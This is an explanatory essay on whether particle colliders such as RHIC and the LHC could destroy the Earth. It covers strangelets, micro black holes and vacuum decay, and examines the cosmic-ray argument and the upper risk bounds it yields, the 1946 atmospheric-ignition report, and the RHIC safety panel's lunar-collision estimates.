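# Could a Particle Collider Destroy the Earth? The Safety Debates and the Argument from Cosmic Rays

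## What do colliders do, and why compare them with cosmic rays?

A particle collider accelerates two beams of subatomic particles in opposite directions and steers them into each other. Some of each collision's energy becomes new particles, most of which decay almost at once, and detectors around the collision point record the debris. Two colliders have drawn most of the public alarm. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, started up in 2008 and collides protons and sometimes lead nuclei.

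Before each machine ran, critics asked whether its collisions could start a process that would destroy the Earth. Both laboratories commissioned physicists to investigate. The worries were mostly about three hypothetical events.

A strangelet is a small lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. The fear was that a negatively charged strangelet might absorb the nuclei around it and keep growing. A micro black hole is a black hole of subatomic size, which a collider could make only if gravity is far stronger at short distances than anyone has observed. The fear was that one might fail to evaporate as theory predicts, settle inside the Earth and swallow it. Vacuum decay is a change of empty space to a state of lower energy. It would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached.

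Physicists had theoretical reasons to dismiss all three. They also had an argument that relies much less on theory, and most of the later dispute is about that argument. Cosmic rays are protons and heavier nuclei that arrive from space, some with far more energy than any machine can give a particle. They have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, and all of these are still there. The strength of this argument depends on how similar cosmic-ray collisions are to those in a collider, starting with their energy.

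### Which energy counts

Particle physicists measure energy in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt. A GeV is a billion electronvolts and a TeV is a trillion. At the LHC's design energy, each proton carries 7 TeV, which is a tiny amount of energy. CERN's *Safety of the LHC*, a summary for the general public, compares it to the energy of a mosquito in flight.

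So a collision's total energy doesn't determine whether it is exotic. *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 1999), the report that Brookhaven's director commissioned, points out that if total energy were the right measure, hitting a fastball would be riskier than any accelerator experiment. A fastball carries over 100 joules, while two gold nuclei colliding at RHIC have a combined energy of about 40 TeV, or six millionths of a joule. But the ball's energy is shared among about 10^26 protons and neutrons, so each has less than a hundred-thousandth of an electronvolt. At RHIC each proton or neutron has 100 billion electronvolts.

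The important quantity, then, is the energy packed into a very small volume. Jaffe and colleagues thought a better measure was the energy at which the elementary constituents collide, chiefly quarks and the gluons that bind them. Earlier machines had already collided these constituents at higher energies than RHIC did. RHIC's novelty was the number of quarks involved, hundreds in a head-on gold collision, and the larger volume over which the energy density was high. The strangelet worry attached to RHIC in particular because making a lump of many quarks requires many quarks in one place.

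### A moving particle and one at rest

When a cosmic ray hits a target that is stationary, or nearly so, most of its energy cannot go into making new particles. If a fast proton strikes a stationary one, the debris must carry the original momentum forward, and that motion takes up energy. The energy available to make new particles is called the centre-of-mass energy. In a collider with two equal and opposite beams, the momenta cancel and all of the energy is available, so two 7 TeV protons give 14 TeV.

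For a projectile of energy E striking a particle of mass m at rest, with the speed of light set to 1 and E much larger than m, the rule is

E_cm ≈ √(2 × m × E).

A cosmic-ray proton of 10^17 eV, or 10^8 GeV, that hits a proton in the atmosphere produces a collision energy of about 14 TeV, the LHC's design energy. The target proton has a mass of about 0.94 GeV, and the square root of 2 × 0.94 × 10^8 is about 13,700 GeV. The cosmic-ray proton needs 100,000 TeV to reach this collision energy, compared with 7 TeV for each of the LHC's protons.

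The square root makes fixed-target collisions inefficient, but the most energetic cosmic rays reach about 10^20 eV. *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gives centre-of-mass energies above 100 TeV for these. To match a collision at RHIC, with 100 GeV per nucleon (proton or neutron) in each beam, a cosmic-ray nucleus hitting a nucleus at rest needs only about 20 TeV per nucleon.

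### Counting the natural collisions

Shortly before the LHC started, CERN commissioned its own safety review. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated how often cosmic rays have already caused collisions like the LHC's. Cosmic rays of 10^17 eV or more hit each square centimetre of the Earth at a rate of about 5×10^-14 per second, or about one every 600,000 years. The Earth's surface is about 5×10^18 square centimetres, so about 250,000 of these cosmic rays hit the planet every second. Over 4.5 billion years, or about 1.4×10^17 seconds, that makes more than 3×10^22 hits.

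At its design rate, the LHC would produce about a billion proton collisions a second in each of its two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS. Running for about ten million seconds a year, it would produce about 10^17 in each over the planned life of the experiments. Ellis and colleagues concluded that cosmic rays have already subjected the Earth to the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

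The natural total is larger only because the Earth is so old. The LHC produces collisions in one detector about 4,000 times faster than cosmic rays produce them over the entire planet, so it passes a year's worth of natural collisions in a little over two hours.

The count is also rough. CERN's public summary gives about a million LHC experiments, while the technical review gives a hundred thousand. The review also assumes that the incoming particles are protons. Ellis and colleagues note that if they were all heavier nuclei made up of A nucleons, the count would fall by a factor of about A. A nucleus divides its energy among its nucleons, so it needs A times as much energy to match the LHC. Cosmic rays become scarce quickly as energy rises, and the nucleus's extra nucleons make up for only part of the loss. For iron, with 56 nucleons, the count would fall from 100,000 LHC programmes to about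 2,000.

The margin is wide again for larger bodies. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, and cosmic-ray collisions there have equalled about a billion LHC programmes. Ellis and colleagues multiplied that by the number of stars in a galaxy and the number of galaxies in the visible universe, about 10^11 each, and got a total of about 10^31 programmes.

### The argument and the bound it yields

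Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, called this comparison the standard answer whenever a new accelerator raises the question. The cosmic-ray argument has the following steps.

1. The same physical laws govern collisions in a machine and collisions in nature. The same particles meeting at the same centre-of-mass energy have the same chance of producing any given result.
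2. Cosmic rays have made N collisions at or above the collider's energy. The collider will make n, and n is far smaller than N.
3. If any of the N had set off a catastrophe, astronomers would see the effects, for instance in planets or stars that no longer exist.
4. They see nothing of the kind.
5. So the chance of catastrophe in a single collision is unlikely to be much above 1/N, and the chance over the collider's whole run is unlikely to be much above n/N.

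The last step is elementary probability. Suppose each collision has a small chance q of causing a disaster. The chance that N collisions all happen without one is (1 − q)^N, which is very close to e^(−qN). That is 37 per cent if q is 1/N, but only about 1 in 22,000 if q is 10/N. A record of N collisions without disaster is therefore strong evidence against any q much larger than 1/N. Since n collisions in a collider carry a combined risk of about n × q, the collider's total risk is at most roughly n/N.

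Jaffe and colleagues expected about 2×10^11 gold collisions over RHIC's ten-year life. For vacuum decay, the relevant natural collisions are all those whose effects could have reached us by now, and they estimated about 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei. Dividing the first number by the second gives a ceiling of 2×10^-36 on the risk. However, N, the number of natural collisions, depends on how closely they must resemble RHIC's. Very heavy nuclei like gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are about ten billion times rarer. Counting only those collisions raises the ceiling to 2×10^-26, which is still minute.

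The Earth's survival sets a much weaker limit on the risk from the LHC. Cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes of collisions on Earth, so the chance that one programme would destroy the planet is at most about 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 2,000 if every cosmic ray were an iron nucleus. Neither limit is low enough to be a good guarantee of a planet's safety. The Sun's survival would lower the first limit to one in a billion, and the survival of other stars would lower it much further, provided those collisions are equivalent to the LHC's.

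The 1 in 100,000 figure is an upper bound on the probability that the LHC destroys the world, not an estimate of that probability. The physicist Adrian Kent pressed this distinction on the RHIC reviewers in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), describing the cosmic-ray figures as risk bounds rather than risk estimates. A bound marks only the level above which the evidence would have looked different, so the true probability may lie anywhere below it. Kent thought the risk at RHIC was exactly zero if current theory is right, and every one of the published bounds is compatible with that.

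If cosmic rays had begun to fall on the Earth only a year ago, N would be smaller than the number of collisions the LHC makes, and the Earth's record would give no useful upper bound on the risk. Yet the LHC would be exactly as safe or dangerous as it is now. The strength of a bound can depend on the length of the record, and it does not measure how plausible the disaster was to begin with.

Even with this distinction, a collider's defenders still have to show that the bound is low enough. Kent proposed that someone who has only a bound should suppose the risk equals it and ask whether the experiment should still go ahead. If the answer is no, the bound is not enough and other arguments are needed. He added that the bounds rest on theoretical assumptions, so a very small figure deserves no more confidence than those assumptions do. Jaffe and colleagues agreed that no limit survives if one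 allows arbitrarily bad physics, but insisted that finding a way around a bound does not make the disaster more likely. Both points seem logically right to me, which is why the debate moved on to which assumptions were reasonable.

### The speed objection

The numbered argument is missing a premise. Two collisions with equal centre-of-mass energy are alike at the moment of impact, but a strangelet or black hole would do its damage afterwards, in the surrounding matter, where its speed makes a difference.

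Physicists describe speeds close to that of light by the Lorentz factor, the ratio of a particle's total energy to its energy at rest. A stationary particle has a Lorentz factor of 1. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, anything it produces moves off with a typical Lorentz factor of E/E_cm, where E is the cosmic ray's energy and E_cm is the energy available in the collision. This is about 100 at RHIC-equivalent energy (20 TeV / 0.2 TeV) and about 7,000 at LHC-equivalent energy (100,000 TeV / 14 TeV). A Lorentz factor of 7,000 means a speed about three metres per second below that of light.

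In a collider the momenta of the two beams cancel, so a heavy product can come out almost at rest relative to the laboratory. Dar and colleagues called this a potential flaw in the traditional argument from cosmic rays. A fast strangelet would almost certainly break up against the first nuclei it hit, whereas one moving at less than about a tenth of the speed of light would have a fair chance of surviving and coming to rest. Similarly, an electrically neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, but one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay inside it.

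The contrast in speed is less sharp than "almost at rest" suggests, because both colliders and cosmic rays make products with a range of speeds. When two protons collide, the quarks that meet seldom carry equal shares of momentum, so Giddings and Mangano found that most black holes made at the LHC would exceed 11 kilometres per second, the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. To be safe, they assumed that some would not. Cosmic-ray collisions also throw out fragments at different speeds, and a few may be slow relative to the target. How many depends on how the product forms, which nobody can measure for a particle that may not exist.

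The objection does not apply to vacuum decay, because a bubble of new vacuum would expand at nearly the speed of light however fast its source was moving. For strangelets and black holes, it removes much of the reassurance provided by the Earth's survival, so physicists had to look for places where the products of natural collisions would end up slow. This can happen in space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet nearly head-on, and inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop products that would pass through the Earth.

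## What ended the early fears of igniting the air or upsetting the vacuum?

Decades before anyone built RHIC, physicists asked whether their own experiments might destroy the Earth. In the 1940s, some of those at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, worried that an explosion could start an unstoppable nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans. The worry about the vacuum reached print in 1983, when Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a powerful enough accelerator might push empty space into a state of lower energy. Physicists settled the fear about the air by calculating that the reaction would die out, and the fear about the vacuum by counting the collisions that had already occurred in nature.

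### Whether air can burn

Nitrogen makes up nearly four-fifths of the air. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other electrically, but at extreme temperatures they collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy. If one pocket of burning air could heat the next to the same temperature, the reaction would spread around the planet. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller examined this possibility in LA-602, a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

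The question was whether each newly heated region would gain energy faster than it lost it. The gain depends on how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. The fusion products share their energy with the surrounding nuclei and electrons. The loss comes mainly from hot electrons, which radiate whenever nuclei deflect them. Air is very transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes the heated region.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose values that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei that touched would always react, and that every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Even so, radiation carried off more energy than fusion supplied at every temperature, according to the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The ratio of losses to gains, which they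 called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. The fireball of a much larger bomb would lose additional energy, because light would collide with hot electrons on its way out and take more energy from them.

A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of energy losses to gains, not a probability. It means that losses exceeded gains by 60 per cent on assumptions chosen to favour ignition.

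The report's ending is more guarded. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they allowed a "distant probability" that a more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. They called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and good experimental data were lacking. They gave no probability of catastrophe, and Kent found no way to derive one from their results.

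In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California returned to the problem and concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a nuclear detonation under any circumstances. A detonation in the oceans would require about twenty times their actual proportion of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to set it off.

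### Three in a million

A probability became attached to the story through a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on her interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the wartime bomb project. By her account, he had decided not to proceed with the tests if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science also reports his remark that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". That remark is hard to reconcile with accepting a risk of almost three in a million.

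In April 2000 Kent tried to find out where Compton's number came from. He contacted Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos and who replied through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe considered the analysis by Konopinski and his colleagues definitive. In his view, the conditions for a runaway reaction could not plausibly arise, so nobody could make a meaningful statement about probabilities. He suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

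Bethe's explanation is second-hand and came more than half a century after the events, but it agrees with the written analysis, which contains no step that could yield three in a million. Kent thought Compton probably did state that figure, because Compton never corrected Buck in public. If so, the figure, now cited in arguments about AI, is evidence of how much risk Compton would accept in wartime rather than of how large the risk was.

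### How a vacuum could decay

Physicists describe space as filled with fields, and particles as disturbances in those fields. The vacuum is the state in which the fields are at a minimum of energy. That minimum may be only a local one, like a hollow on a hillside with a deeper valley beyond the ridge. Such a vacuum is metastable. It survives small disturbances, but a large enough one, or a rare quantum fluctuation, could carry a region of space over or through the energy barrier to a state of lower energy.

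A small region that makes the crossing usually collapses again. The 2026 essay *Destroying the universe* compares it to a bubble in a fizzy drink. Creating the bubble's surface costs energy, while filling its volume with the lower-energy state releases energy. If the wall costs σ per unit area and the new vacuum releases ε per unit volume, a bubble of radius R has energy

E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε.

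The surface term dominates in a small bubble, so the bubble shrinks to lower its energy. Beyond the critical radius, R = 2σ/ε, it grows instead. To start a growing bubble, a disturbance therefore has to supply at least the energy of the critical bubble, 16πσ³/(3ε²), in the right shape. The growing bubble releases so much energy that its wall accelerates to nearly the speed of light. Particles inside would have different properties, and ordinary matter could not survive.

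The speed objection does not apply here, because such a bubble would spread in every direction however fast its source was moving. The wall's speed also means that far more natural collisions count as evidence. A strangelet that destroyed a distant star would not harm the Earth, but a bubble that started billions of light years away could have reached us by now.

Astronomers could not watch a vacuum bubble approach, because its light would reach us only just before its wall did. The evidence against such bubbles is therefore our own survival. A separate difficulty is whether survival can count as evidence, since nobody would be left to observe the alternative.

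### Counting the collisions that could have reached us

Hut writes in *Vacuum Stability* that the question was whether future accelerators might exceed anything that happens naturally on Earth. By his figures, the most violent cosmic-ray collisions in the upper atmosphere reach about a thousand TeV, but head-on collisions between two cosmic rays in space can be far more violent. Hut and Rees concluded that about 100,000 collisions at or above 10^11 GeV, or 100 million TeV, had already taken place in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. That energy is about seven million times the LHC's design energy.

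*Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) sets out a method that can be used to check the size of this number. The number of collisions is roughly the product of the universe's age, its volume, the square of the density of cosmic rays, the effective target area of each particle and the speed of light. Strumia's rounded figures imply about one cosmic ray above 10^20 eV in every 150 trillion cubic kilometres, a cube about 50,000 kilometres across. The product is a little over 10,000, within a factor of ten of Hut and Rees's answer.

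By itself, a count of 100,000 collisions limits the chance of decay only to about one in 100,000 per collision, which is too weak to show that a machine making 10^17 collisions is safe. For the LHC, the argument also requires either assuming that higher-energy collisions are at least as dangerous or counting collisions at the LHC's own energy. That count is easy to make because cosmic rays are far more common at lower energies. The same rough calculation at 14 TeV gives well over 10^40 collisions.

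Strumia argues that even these totals are probably much too low. The standard estimate assumes that cosmic rays are spread evenly through space, but compact objects such as strongly magnetised neutron stars probably accelerate many of them, and the particles would be crowded together near those objects. The number of collisions depends on the square of the density, so this crowding would raise the total sharply. Because astronomers have not identified the sources, Strumia's correction ranges from a factor of about a million to 10^59. Any correction in that range would tighten the bound.

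### The bound for gold

The 1983 paper dealt with elementary particles, but RHIC collides large nuclei. Hut extended the analysis to heavy ions in a talk at Brookhaven that September, which he published the following year. Jaffe and colleagues credit the estimate of 10^47 comparable collisions to Hut and Rees, but Hut attributes the heavy-ion work to his later paper. The upper limit of 2×10^-36 on RHIC's risk comes from that estimate, which is for iron nuclei.

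To convert the count for gold, Jaffe and colleagues give a formula. At RHIC's energy, the number of natural collisions between nuclei of mass number A is

N ≈ 10^47 × (abundance relative to iron)² × (56/A)^2.7.

Gold's rarity, squared, accounts for the ten-billion-fold reduction behind the review's printed ceiling of 2×10^-26. The last factor, with A at 197, is about 0.034 and lowers the count by another thirty. That leaves about 3×10^35 collisions, more than eleven orders of magnitude below the count for iron. The ceiling on RHIC's risk becomes

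2×10^11 / 3×10^35 ≈ 6×10^-25.

The printed upper limit leaves out the last factor. If the abundance compares nuclei with equal total energy, gold needs the extra penalty because it divides its energy among more nucleons. The exponent of 2.7 is roughly what this reasoning gives after allowing for gold's larger size as a target. If the abundance already compares nuclei with equal energy per nucleon, the penalty should disappear, and the upper limit falls to about 10^-26.

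The data are at least as uncertain. In 2000 Jaffe and colleagues knew of no direct measurements above 10 GeV per nucleon of cosmic-ray nuclei heavier than the iron and nickel group. A cosmic ray must carry 20,000 GeV per nucleon to match RHIC's collision energy when it hits a stationary target. The team extrapolated from lower energies, where estimates of the abundance of these heavier nuclei ranged from 10^-5 to 10^-4, and used the lower value. An error of a factor of a billion in the unfavourable direction would still leave the ceiling below one in 10^15.

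### What the Higgs boson changed

In 1983 a metastable vacuum was only a possibility that no known law ruled out. In 2012 the LHC's experiments discovered the Higgs boson, with a mass of about 125 GeV. Physicists could then calculate whether the Standard Model, the accepted theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, predicts a metastable vacuum.

The energy stored in the Higgs field depends on how strongly the field interacts with itself. The strength of this interaction changes with energy, and the top quark, the heaviest known particle, drives it downward. If it becomes negative, a very strong Higgs field has less energy than the vacuum we live in. At the best-fit values of the measured masses and forces, the field's energy peaks at a field strength of around 10^10 GeV, about 700,000 times the LHC's collision energy, and at higher strengths it falls below the energy of our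 vacuum.

Whether the vacuum is stable depends sensitively on the top quark's mass. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) uses a value of 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV and concludes that the data favour metastability without ruling out full stability. According to the figures collected in *Global analysis of a minimally extended scotogenic model* (2026), this mass would have to be 1.9 standard deviations lower for the vacuum to be stable, so the threshold is near 171.1 GeV. A more precise value, 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV, lies 5.1 standard deviations above that threshold. But it comes from fitting simulated collisions to real ones, and the mass used in a simulation need not equal the mass in the theory. Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, expect that a future electron–positron collider could measure a well-defined top mass to within a few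 hundredths of a GeV, which would remove most of this ambiguity.

Any such verdict also assumes that no unknown particle or force between the LHC's energies and 10^10 GeV changes the calculation. *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that this extrapolation holds at about 80 per cent, which is a personal judgement.

Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz calculated in 2018 that if the vacuum is metastable, it should last well over 10^100 years, and more than 10^50 years with 95 per cent confidence. The universe is about 10^10 years old.

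Whether a collision could speed up vacuum decay requires a separate calculation. Strumia found that the smallest Higgs bubble able to grow would hold about 500 joules, the energy of a few fastballs, in a region a few billion times smaller than a proton. That energy is about 200 million times the energy of a proton collision at the LHC. It would also have to take the form of about 1,000 Higgs quanta moving together as a single wave.

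Two colliding particles almost never turn into such a wave. Strumia estimated the chance at roughly e^-1000, or one in 10^434. Even his most generous count of natural collisions near the critical energy is below e^160, or about 10^69. A fireball of many particles, the kind a heavy-ion collision makes, would not make the wave likely either. Heat supplies energy to cross the barrier but also raises it, and Strumia concluded that the rate stays exponentially small at any temperature.

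These results leave the 1983 argument intact, because Hut and Rees never assumed that the vacuum was stable. But if Strumia is right, two-particle collisions could not have triggered this particular decay, so the fact that they haven't is no evidence that the Higgs vacuum is stable. He also estimated that 1,000 cosmic rays have never met in one place at the necessary energy. The cosmic-ray record would therefore not be evidence for the safety of a machine that focused 1,000 Higgs bosons onto a single point, which Strumia discusses only as a fantasy. For RHIC and the LHC, the light-cone count matters most for instabilities that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on a theory of how the decay would start.

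### Tiny black holes as seeds

Bubbles in a fizzy drink form most easily on the sides of the bottle, where an imperfection supplies part of their surface. Some physicists have argued that small black holes could similarly help bubbles form in a metastable vacuum. A black hole radiates as if it were hot, and the smaller it is, the hotter it gets. On this view, a small enough black hole could trigger vacuum decay before it evaporates.

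Most of the recent calculations suggest that black holes do not readily trigger vacuum decay. *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) finds that black holes formed by infalling matter speed up decay only weakly. In *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay* (2026), the bubbles start out fast but lose their energy to radiation, which prevents a runaway. *False vacuum decay around black holes* (2026), a first-principles calculation, attributes the weak effect to the hole's radiation thinning out with distance, which leaves too little heat where the bubble has to grow. It concludes that the assumption that black holes are enough to trigger decay is most likely wrong for the Higgs field too. The question remains open, and *Vacuum Decay and Baryogenesis Associated with Primordial Black Holes at Finite Temperature* (2026) still models black holes that assist the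 decay.

A collider would matter to this dispute only if gravity were strong enough at short distances for the collider to make black holes. In that case, cosmic-ray collisions would also have made them throughout our past light cone. A black hole's speed relative to the Earth does not affect its chance of starting a bubble before it evaporates, so each of those natural black holes would have been as good a test as one made at the LHC.

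## Did the argument rule out dangerous strangelets at RHIC?

The scare over RHIC began with a letter about black holes. In March 1999 *Scientific American* ran an article on the new collider, "A Little Big Bang", and several readers wrote in alarm. The magazine printed some of their letters in July with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek. A Phys-L mailing-list post from that month, *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (1999), reproduces the exchange. One reader, Walter Wagner, asked whether RHIC might create a miniature black hole that would sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet within minutes. He had calculated that the machine's energy was too low for this, but he allowed that his calculations might be wrong.

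Wilczek replied that RHIC would come nowhere near making a black hole. He then raised something Wagner had not mentioned, a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collisions would produce strangelets. One might fear that a strangelet would convert the matter around it, as the fictional substance ice-9 freezes an ocean on contact. Wilczek thought this implausible too, because strangelets were "not aggressive" and would start out very small.

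On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang Machine Could Destroy Earth". According to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*, the *Sunday Times* reported that Brookhaven had set up a committee to investigate whether the project could go "disastrously wrong". Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, said he had decided weeks earlier to ask some leading physicists to explain why the wilder speculations weren't credible. He also issued a statement that responsible scientists had already found "no chance" of disaster. That day a reporter asked the laboratory whether RHIC had made a black hole that swallowed John F. Kennedy Jr.'s plane as it flew past Long Island. In August Brookhaven National Laboratory (1999) reported in its staff bulletin that friends and relatives were asking employees, half-jokingly, about black holes and strangelets.

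Marburger's panel consisted of Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek. Jaffe had helped develop the theory of strangelets, and in July he had told *Newsday* that the idea of one endangering the planet was "preposterous". The members knew the subject as well as anyone, but two of the four had dismissed the danger in print before the panel reported.

### How a strangelet could consume the Earth

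Quarks obey the exclusion principle, which forbids two identical quarks from occupying the same state. Packing many up and down quarks together therefore forces some into high-energy states. Turning some into strange quarks opens up new low-energy states, but strange quarks are heavier, so making them takes energy. A. R. Bodmer in 1971 and Edward Witten in 1984 suggested that the conversion might still lower the total energy, which would make strange matter more stable than ordinary nuclei.

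The survival of ordinary matter doesn't refute this idea. An iron nucleus would have to convert about 56 quarks at once to become a strangelet, because converting only one or a few raises its energy. This is so improbable that iron would last practically forever. But a strangelet that already existed could absorb nuclei and convert their quarks a few at a time. Both Dar and colleagues and Jaffe and colleagues describe how this could become a runaway reaction.

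1. A collision makes a small, negatively charged strangelet that is slow enough to stop without breaking up. It comes to rest within a few millimetres of concrete.
2. The strangelet and a nearby nucleus attract each other, because nuclei are positively charged. They fuse, which releases energy and leaves a larger strangelet.
3. The larger strangelet now has a positive charge and repels other nuclei. If its state of lowest energy is a negative one, however, it captures electrons until its charge is negative again.
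4. It then attracts another nucleus. Strangelets have no maximum size, and a bigger one has more quarks that can capture electrons, so the growth is exponential.
5. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it is heavy enough to break the chemical bonds beneath it and fall to the centre of the Earth. Above about 1.5 billionths of a gram it is larger than an atom, and gravity and heat can feed it without any electrical attraction.

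The process would end with a ball about 100 metres in radius containing nearly all the Earth's mass. If it ran fast enough, the release of energy would resemble a supernova.

Jaffe and colleagues saw several ways the growth might stop early. The strangelet might reach a size at which its most stable charge was positive, there might be no stable size close enough for it to grow into, or the energy released by fusion might break it into fragments. But the panel could not calculate whether any of these would happen, and did not rely on them. It knew of no absolute barrier to the growth of a dangerous strangelet, so its case depended on showing that RHIC wouldn't make one.

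### Four things that all have to be true

Strangelets could be dangerous only if strange matter was stable in bulk without the enormous pressure found inside a neutron star. The force between quarks is on average repulsive in quark matter. In the simple models available, strange matter holds together only if the energy needed to confine quarks is lower than physicists usually assume. Astronomers had found no evidence of strange matter, and searches for atoms with abnormally heavy nuclei, such as nitrogen with a mass of 100 instead of 14, had turned up none. Jaffe and colleagues thought stability "unlikely, but not impossible".

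To be dangerous, small lumps of strange matter also had to last, since a collision could make only small ones. Forming a surface takes energy, as it does in a water droplet, and a small lump has a lot of surface for its volume. Physicists measure a strangelet's size by its baryon number, which is its number of quarks divided by three, so a proton or neutron has a baryon number of one. The panel thought strangelets with baryon numbers below about 10 to 30 were unlikely to be stable. An unstable strangelet would shed protons and neutrons, usually within about 10^-23 seconds and at the slowest in under 10^-8 seconds. A dangerous one would have to last about 10^-7 seconds to leave the detector and stop in the surrounding material.

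For there to be any danger, RHIC also had to be able to make a strangelet. A strangelet is a cold object, held together by tens of MeV at most, while the fireball of a heavy-ion collision has a temperature of 100 MeV or more. The panel repeated a comparison between producing a strangelet this way and making an ice cube in a furnace. A strangelet also needs many strange quarks and a high density of baryons in the same place. Collisions at RHIC's energy make most of their strange quarks in the middle of the fireball, while most of the original baryons fly on in the debris of the two nuclei.

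Jaffe and colleagues put a number on this from experiments at Brookhaven's older accelerator, the AGS, which fired gold nuclei at stationary targets. Particles from a collision sometimes stick together, and each added baryon cut the yield by a factor of about 50. Physicists had estimated that each strange quark would cut it by another factor of five. A deuteron, a nucleus of two baryons, forms about once per collision. A negative strangelet with 20 baryons needs 18 more of them, and 22 strange quarks, so its yield per collision is about

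0.02^18 × 0.2^22 ≈ 10^-46.

Multiplying this probability by RHIC's 2×10^11 collisions gives a chance of 2×10^-35 over ten years. The panel considered this a generous overestimate, because it assumes that a cluster of ordinary particles always reorganises itself into strange matter. But the estimate also extends a measured trend across an enormous range, and the AGS searches for strangelets had a sensitivity of only about one in 10^9 collisions. A different calculation treats the fireball as a gas in thermal equilibrium. It gave about one positively charged strangelet of the same baryon number in 2×10^27 collisions, and the yield of negative ones would be much smaller. Both methods predict that RHIC would be less likely to make strangelets than the lower-energy AGS.

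In one proposed mechanism, a strangelet might form if the fireball cooled slowly by evaporation, shedding anti-strange quarks faster than strange ones and leaving a lump rich in strange quarks. This would require many baryons in the fireball, but the panel expected fewer at RHIC than at lower energies. Evidence from CERN also suggested that fireballs cool by expanding rapidly instead.

Finally, the strangelet's stable charge had to be negative. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks have no net charge, but the strange quark's extra mass should make it the least common of the three, which leaves a positive charge. Strong enough forces between quarks could reverse this by favouring strange quarks. The same forces would tend to unbind strange matter, so it is hard for a strangelet to be both negative and stable.

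A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and sit in a solid like any other atom. Jaffe and colleagues calculated how often a strangelet with 396 baryons, about as many as RHIC's two colliding gold nuclei contain, would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature. They found a rate of roughly 10^-200,000 per second.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found an exception to this reassurance. Inside the Sun, gravitational pressure could overcome electrical repulsion, so a positive strangelet might start a runaway reaction there. A strangelet would not reach the Sun by itself, but a detector part containing one might be reused in a probe sent towards it. Kent thought the risk was small but wanted any material that might contain a strangelet to be handled carefully.

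Jaffe and colleagues wrote that RHIC could be dangerous only if several independent theoretical arguments were all wrong. The arguments about stability, size and charge are less independent than this suggests, because all three use similar rough models of quark matter. The argument about production is better supported, because it starts from measured yields.

### What the Moon's survival could show

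The panel chose the Moon as its natural test. Cosmic rays that strike a star or a planet with an atmosphere mostly hit light nuclei, which are unlikely to make strange matter, but the Moon's bare surface contains iron. The panel assumed the lowest iron abundance measured at the Apollo landing sites, about 1.2 per cent of atoms. Every second, about 60 billion iron nuclei with at least 10 GeV per nucleon, roughly the AGS energy, hit iron nuclei on the Moon. Over five billion years that adds up to about 10^28 collisions, none of which has turned the Moon into strange matter.

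But only slow strangelets would count, because faster ones are more likely to break up before they stop in lunar soil. By the panel's formula, a negative strangelet with 20 baryons has about a 1 in 6 chance of stopping intact if it is moving at a tenth of the speed of light, and about a 1 in 1,400 chance at a fifth. The bound therefore depends on the distribution of strangelet speeds. The panel's best guess was that strangelets form mainly from the debris of the two original nuclei, which keeps roughly the same motion as the nuclei. One nucleus in a lunar collision is at rest, so some of these strangelets would be slow. To allow for those that break up, the panel divided the lunar counts by a million, slightly more than its least favourable assumption about speeds required.

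The upper limit on RHIC's risk is the collider's 2×10^11 collisions divided by the number of equivalent lunar collisions, so it depends on which lunar collisions count as equivalent. In the table, "gold" includes all nuclei of similar or greater weight.

| Lunar collisions treated as equivalent to RHIC's | Number over the Moon's life | After dividing by a million | Ceiling on the risk from ten years of RHIC |
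|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at AGS energy | 10^28 | 10^22 | 2×10^-11 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC energy | 2×10^22 | 2×10^16 | 10^-5 |
| Gold on iron, at AGS energy | 10^23 | 10^17 | 2×10^-6 |
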